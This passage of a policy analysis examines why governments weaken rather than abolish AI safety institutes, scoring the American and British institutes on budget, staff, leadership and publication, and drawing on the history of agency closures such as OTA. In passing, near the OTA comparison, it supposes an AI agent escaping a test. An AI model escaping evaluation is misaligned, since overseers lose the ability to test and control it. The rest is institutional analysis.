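Official reasons are also weak evidence, because governments mostly wrote them after the decision and sometimes changed them. For example, Japan's Cabinet Office connected the country's institute, J-AISI, with the British summit, but in slides from July 2026 J-AISI traced its creation to the Hiroshima AI Process. An investigator who found only one of these documents would classify the case differently depending on which one it was.

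Existing research does little to explain why governments create AI safety institutes. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues explicitly excluded that question from their comparison, and the Centre for Future Generations listed the reasons behind the institutes' goals as an open question. Work published since then mostly describes institutes, evaluates them or covers a single country. *From Turing to Tomorrow* covers Britain, and the Carnegie Endowment's study covers China. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the British institute's legitimacy as strained, partly because ministers created it without legislation, but does not examine why they chose to do so. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test rival explanations across countries.

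*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) examines the public lists in which governments disclose the AI systems they use. It treats clusters of registers in time and place as a hint that governments may have influenced one another, but not as a test of whether they learned, competed or copied. Similar registers can also appear because governments face similar administrative problems. A study of AI safety institutes would need the same caution, and to separate these explanations it would need dated drafts and interviews from several countries, including some that considered an institute and decided against it.

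## Why institutes are weakened more readily than abolished

By December 2026, no public record showed a national government abolishing its AI safety institute. The American institute came closest. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, wrote that it "was dismantled and repurposed in less than 2 years". The government did repurpose it, but the institute kept its host, budget and most of its tests in 2025, and it was still examining unreleased models in 2026.

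Britain abolished the ministry that housed its institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. Such a move can still do damage. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, has warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports.

### Scoring the two institutes

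The tables below show the seven indicators of weakening for the American and British institutes. The first column is a baseline, and each of the other two shows changes since the previous date. Each entry has a source, except where it is based only on finding no report of a loss, which is weaker evidence than a source confirming that nothing changed.

In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI platform for federal agencies, develop ways of assessing AI tools before and after agencies start using them. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) gives the terms. In May CAISI gained access to models from three more developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement that the Commerce Department later took down. The account of CAISI's leadership and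 departures comes from AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

| American institute | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Up to $10 million; Szakal | No loss, still $10 million; FedScoop | Small gain from a loan; Transformer |
| Staff | 20 to 25 in the summer; Reich | Small loss, most still there in March; Reich | Some loss, size unknown; AP |
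| Leadership | Permanent director; CSIS | Loss, director gone; Reich | Further loss, two directors gone; AP |
| Mandate | Testing, guidance and a national security role; Center for AI Policy | Redirected; U.S. Department of Commerce | Mixed: new procurement work; Smith. NSA leads on cyber risks; Federal Register |
| Access to models | Two developers; NIST | No withdrawals by March; Reich | Gain, three more developers; NIST |
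| Freedom to publish | Two reports on American models; the institute's own publications | Unclear, reports on Chinese models only; MeriTalk | Loss, public reports halted; Hindustan Times |
| Independence | No interference reported | No interference reported | Probable loss, informal reporting to the White House; AP |

Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and as the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She stayed on as vice-chair, but losing a full-time technical leader matters even when nobody forced her out.

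| British institute | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £100 million to start in 2023; TIME | About £66 million a year; Mint | Gain, another £120 million; The Straits Times |
| Staff | No reliable figure | Just over 100 technical staff in 2025/26; DSIT | No known loss, over three times CAISI's staff; Transformer |
| Leadership | Permanent director; Transformer | Small loss, interim director; Transformer | Mixed: permanent director; UKTN. Technology chief stepped back; Cabinet Office |
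| Mandate | Four subjects, including social harms; UK government | Redirected; UK Parliament | No known loss after the move; Verdict |
| Access to models | Voluntary early access; TIME | No loss reported | Temporary loss, then regained; Infosecurity Magazine |
| Freedom to publish | Review of its first year; AI Security Institute | No loss reported | No loss, named Chinese models in its results; AI Security Institute |
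| Independence | No interference reported | No interference reported | No interference reported |

A change of name does not reliably show how much an institute was weakened, or when. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, but the British institute lost little that year, and the American one had already lost its director by the time it was renamed. The most serious American loss, the halt to publication, came a year after the institute's first renaming and more than three months before its second.

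CAISI's losses were in leadership, publication and independence, where the White House could act alone and at once. Its regular budget, which Congress sets, and its access to models, which developers control, did not get worse. In Britain, the clearest loss of 2026 was in access to models, and it resulted from an American decision.

The British institute also reported that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An American government worried about China would presumably want to know this. CAISI had published similar comparisons before the halt, and might otherwise still be publishing them.

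### How long government agencies last

Studies of American agencies seem to disagree about how often governments close them. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, mostly inside cabinet departments, 148 (85 per cent) still existed in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 per cent of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of that period.

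Kaufman and Lewis differ mainly in which agencies they counted. Many of Kaufman's had already survived their early years by 1923. Because he compared two dates, he missed any agency that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his data include those that closed early.

An example with invented risks shows that both findings could be true. Suppose a government creates agencies at a steady pace for 51 years, and each agency has a 10 per cent chance of closing in each of its first ten years and a 0.3 per cent chance in each later year. Someone who follows all of them, as Lewis did, will find that roughly 60 per cent have closed by the end. If, like Kaufman, they instead start with agencies more than ten years old and check them again 50 years later, they will find that 14 per cent have closed.

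Whether an institute has been abolished also depends on the definition used. Kaufman was inclined to count an organisation as surviving if it had kept a continuous identity through changes of name and leadership. The American AI institute survives by that standard, but if every new name counted as a new agency, two agencies would have been abolished in 16 months.

Lewis also found that agencies were more likely to close when opponents of the politicians who had created them came to power. This supports the bargaining account, although a new government may simply have different goals.

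Every AI safety institute has survived so far, but Lewis's figures suggest that this could be because the institutes are young rather than because they are hard to abolish. The ten institutes have existed for a combined total of about 22 years. If agencies faced the same risk of closure every year, Lewis's 62 per cent would imply an annual risk of about 4.7 per cent and a 35 per cent chance that all ten institutes would still exist. With the 10 per cent risk for young agencies in the example above, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Both calculations assume that closures are independent and that American rates apply elsewhere.

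### Why opponents might settle for a weak agency

Terry Moe (1989), in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, explains how an agency can be weak from the start. Opponents in Congress often can't block a new agency, but they can demand concessions, so they ask for a structure that will make it less effective. Supporters, who may lose the next election, write detailed rules to bind their successors, and these rules also make the agency clumsier.

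Workplace safety is one of his examples. When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970, it put the inspectors in the Labor Department, put the researchers in a separate institute under the health department, and sent appeals to an independent commission. An inspector who needed evidence for a new rule therefore depended partly on researchers in another department.

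The executive order of June 2026 also divided responsibility for testing AI models among several agencies. Several of the known participants wanted more control of testing or wanted it to take less time, but none were trying to make it fail. A divided structure can therefore result from rivalry among people who value the work, as well as from opposition to it.

Moe's argument also applies less well to the founding of the American institute. The Biden administration created it without Congress, so opponents had no chance to demand concessions and no part in a settlement they might later have felt bound to respect.

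### How Congress closed its own technical advisers

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was in some ways an American predecessor of the AI safety institutes. Its specialists advised Congress on subjects such as missile defence and energy, and it had no power to regulate. Congress established it by an act in 1972 and put it under a board with six members from each party. By 1995 it had about 200 staff and a budget of roughly $22 million.

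In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years. They had promised to cut spending, and closing one of Congress's own offices, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), was a way to show they meant it. Critics also complained that OTA's reports took too long and that other bodies could do the work. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, tried to save a smaller version, and at one point the House voted to keep it. But the final budget gave OTA only enough money to shut down, and it closed at the end of September 1995.

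Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still had a legal basis, a list of duties and a rule for appointing its board, but no staff. Supporters later tried to revive it but could not get Congress to fund it again.

Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had protected itself for years by staying neutral between the parties. This gave it few enemies, but also few members of Congress who would fight hard for it. An AI safety institute that avoids offending anyone could have the same problem when a government looks for something to cut.

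Congress was OTA's employer, funder and main customer, so a change of control in Congress affected all three relationships at once. CAISI, by contrast, works for the president, gets its money from Congress and depends on companies for the models it tests. If a president lost interest in CAISI, a congressional committee might still want to keep it.

The cuts also had different purposes. In 1995, politicians wanted a smaller Congress, and closing OTA helped achieve that. In 2026, closing CAISI would have saved only $10 million, and the officials who wanted control of testing still had a use for its testers. NIST's May announcement describes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group convened by CAISI through which specialists from across government could take part in evaluations and give feedback. Abolishing CAISI would have broken up that arrangement, and would have been embarrassing the next time an AI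 agent escaped a test. Telling it to stop publishing had almost no drawbacks, and officials could reverse that decision as easily as they had made it.

### Six explanations for weakening

Lewis's finding suggests that a change in the party in power is a likely reason for weakening an institute. This fits early 2025, when the American institute lost its director after Republicans took the White House. The best counterexample is Britain, where Labour won the 2024 election and gave more money to the institute the Conservatives had created. A change of party also cannot explain why CAISI lost more in 2026 than in 2025 under the same president.

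A president's own views might matter more than his party. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts this with Burnham, who wants human control "at every level" of AI development. Trump became more interested in AI that autumn, before the request that CAISI staff report to the White House, which supports this explanation. The June halt doesn't support it, since there is no sign that he cared about the reports. A month after the halt, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and mentioned how hard it was to recruit people who could earn more in industry, according to FedScoop.

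Competition with China could weaken an institute if a government fears that testing will slow its companies down. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) describes two self-reinforcing processes. Insecurity leads a government to invest in AI, which makes its rivals insecure, so they invest too. Insecurity also makes governments unwilling to accept binding rules, and weak rules give them no reason to feel safer. Public pressure after an accident can counter these processes, but it comes late, and companies with growing lobbying budgets resist it.

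CAISI's small budget fits this explanation, since Trump has made winning the AI race a priority. Japan does not fit it, because it sharply increased its institute's funding despite having strong reason to worry about Chinese AI. Even in the United States, rivalry with China created work for CAISI in 2025.

A 2025 paper by Steven Callander provides a theoretical basis for the company influence explanation. According to Wallsten's summary, Callander argues that regulating a new industry is a race in which policymakers try to learn enough to act before the industry becomes powerful enough to shape the rules. The shortened access period in the June order may be an example, but it weakened government testing in general rather than CAISI in particular. OpenAI lobbied for a stronger CAISI, which is evidence against the idea that companies always want weak testers, although the company may have preferred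 CAISI to the alternatives.

Rivalry between civilian and security agencies is the best explanation for the halt to publication. The Hindustan Times reported that analysts thought public findings were unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told AP he thought the administration was treating model safety as a security matter that needed secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

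Involving security officials need not have this result. A former GCHQ official ran Britain's institute for most of a year, and it kept publishing. CAISI had also worked with security specialists through its taskforce before June. The trouble seems to start when security officials can decide what civilian testers publish and the testers have no one senior enough to object.

The last possible explanation is that CAISI has no statutory basis. This helps explain how the White House could change it so quickly, but not why it wanted to. Britain's institute has no statute either, yet ministers gave it more money, and Congress closed OTA even though it had one. The motive for weakening CAISI came mainly from the change of party in 2025 and mainly from the contest between agencies in 2026.

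### What a law can and cannot protect

Transformer expected a statute to improve an institute's recruitment and protect it from political influence. Better recruitment is plausible, since a researcher deciding whether to leave a well-paid job will want to know that the new one will last. The protection depends on the threat, because an act that only founds an institute protects it much better against closure by ministers than against anything that happened to CAISI in 2026.

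| Threat | What a simple founding act would do | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers close the institute | Require the legislature's agreement | A duty to maintain it, where South Korea's act only gives permission |
| The legislature stops the money | Nothing, as with OTA | Funding for several years at a time |
| The leader dismisses the director | Very little | A fixed term and a duty to give reasons |
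| Officials hold back reports | Nothing | A deadline for publishing, with a narrow exception for secret methods |
| Another agency takes over the work | Something, if the act lists the institute's tasks | A right to take part in the other agency's tests |
| Developers refuse access | Nothing | A duty on developers to submit their models |

Each of the stronger measures has drawbacks. In the United States, protecting a director from dismissal may be legally difficult. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* that Congress could not stop a president from dismissing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. An AI safety institute has much less power than the bureau, so the ruling doesn't settle whether Congress could protect an institute's director, but a president would probably cite it.

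A duty to publish is more promising. Suppose an act required an institute to publish a summary of each completed test within 60 days and let officials withhold only details that would help an attacker. To stop all the reports, officials would have to break the law or convince a court that every finding fell under the exception. They could still delay finishing the tests or write summaries too short to be useful. A requirement to tell a legislative committee about each withheld result would make such evasion harder.

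Detailed rules also have the drawback that Moe described. A law that listed the tests used in 2026 might keep an institute running them in 2030, when models had different abilities. It is safer for the law to specify who may change or withhold a result and leave the choice of tests to the specialists.

Legislation would also give opponents the chance to bargain that they didn't have when the institute began. They could accept a permanent centre in return for a low limit on its budget or a narrower list of tasks. The money in the pending American bill already falls well short of what its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs. He offered an amendment raising the sum from $20 million to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody knew the exact amount required, according to FedScoop. (Transformer's sources blamed a procedural rule instead.)

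Moving an institute to a different department can also strengthen it in one way and weaken it in another. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Energy Department has experience of national security work and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, so CAISI might get better equipment there. At the Department of War it might get more money, but its findings would probably be even less likely to reach the public.

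Wallsten proposes an independent research institution entirely outside government, with about fourteen resident scholars, a budget of around $12 million a year and an endowment that its donors cannot take back. If it spent 4 per cent of the endowment each year, it would need about $300 million to start. He would not place it in a university, and points out that in 2024 Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks from advanced technology.

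An endowment would protect the body Wallsten designed from annual budget decisions and from a hostile minister. But the body would study governments, companies and their incentives without access to proprietary models. It could therefore examine whether an AI safety institute had lost its independence, but not take over the institute's tests. Those tests require developers' cooperation and sometimes secret knowledge about weapons, which a government can provide or withhold.
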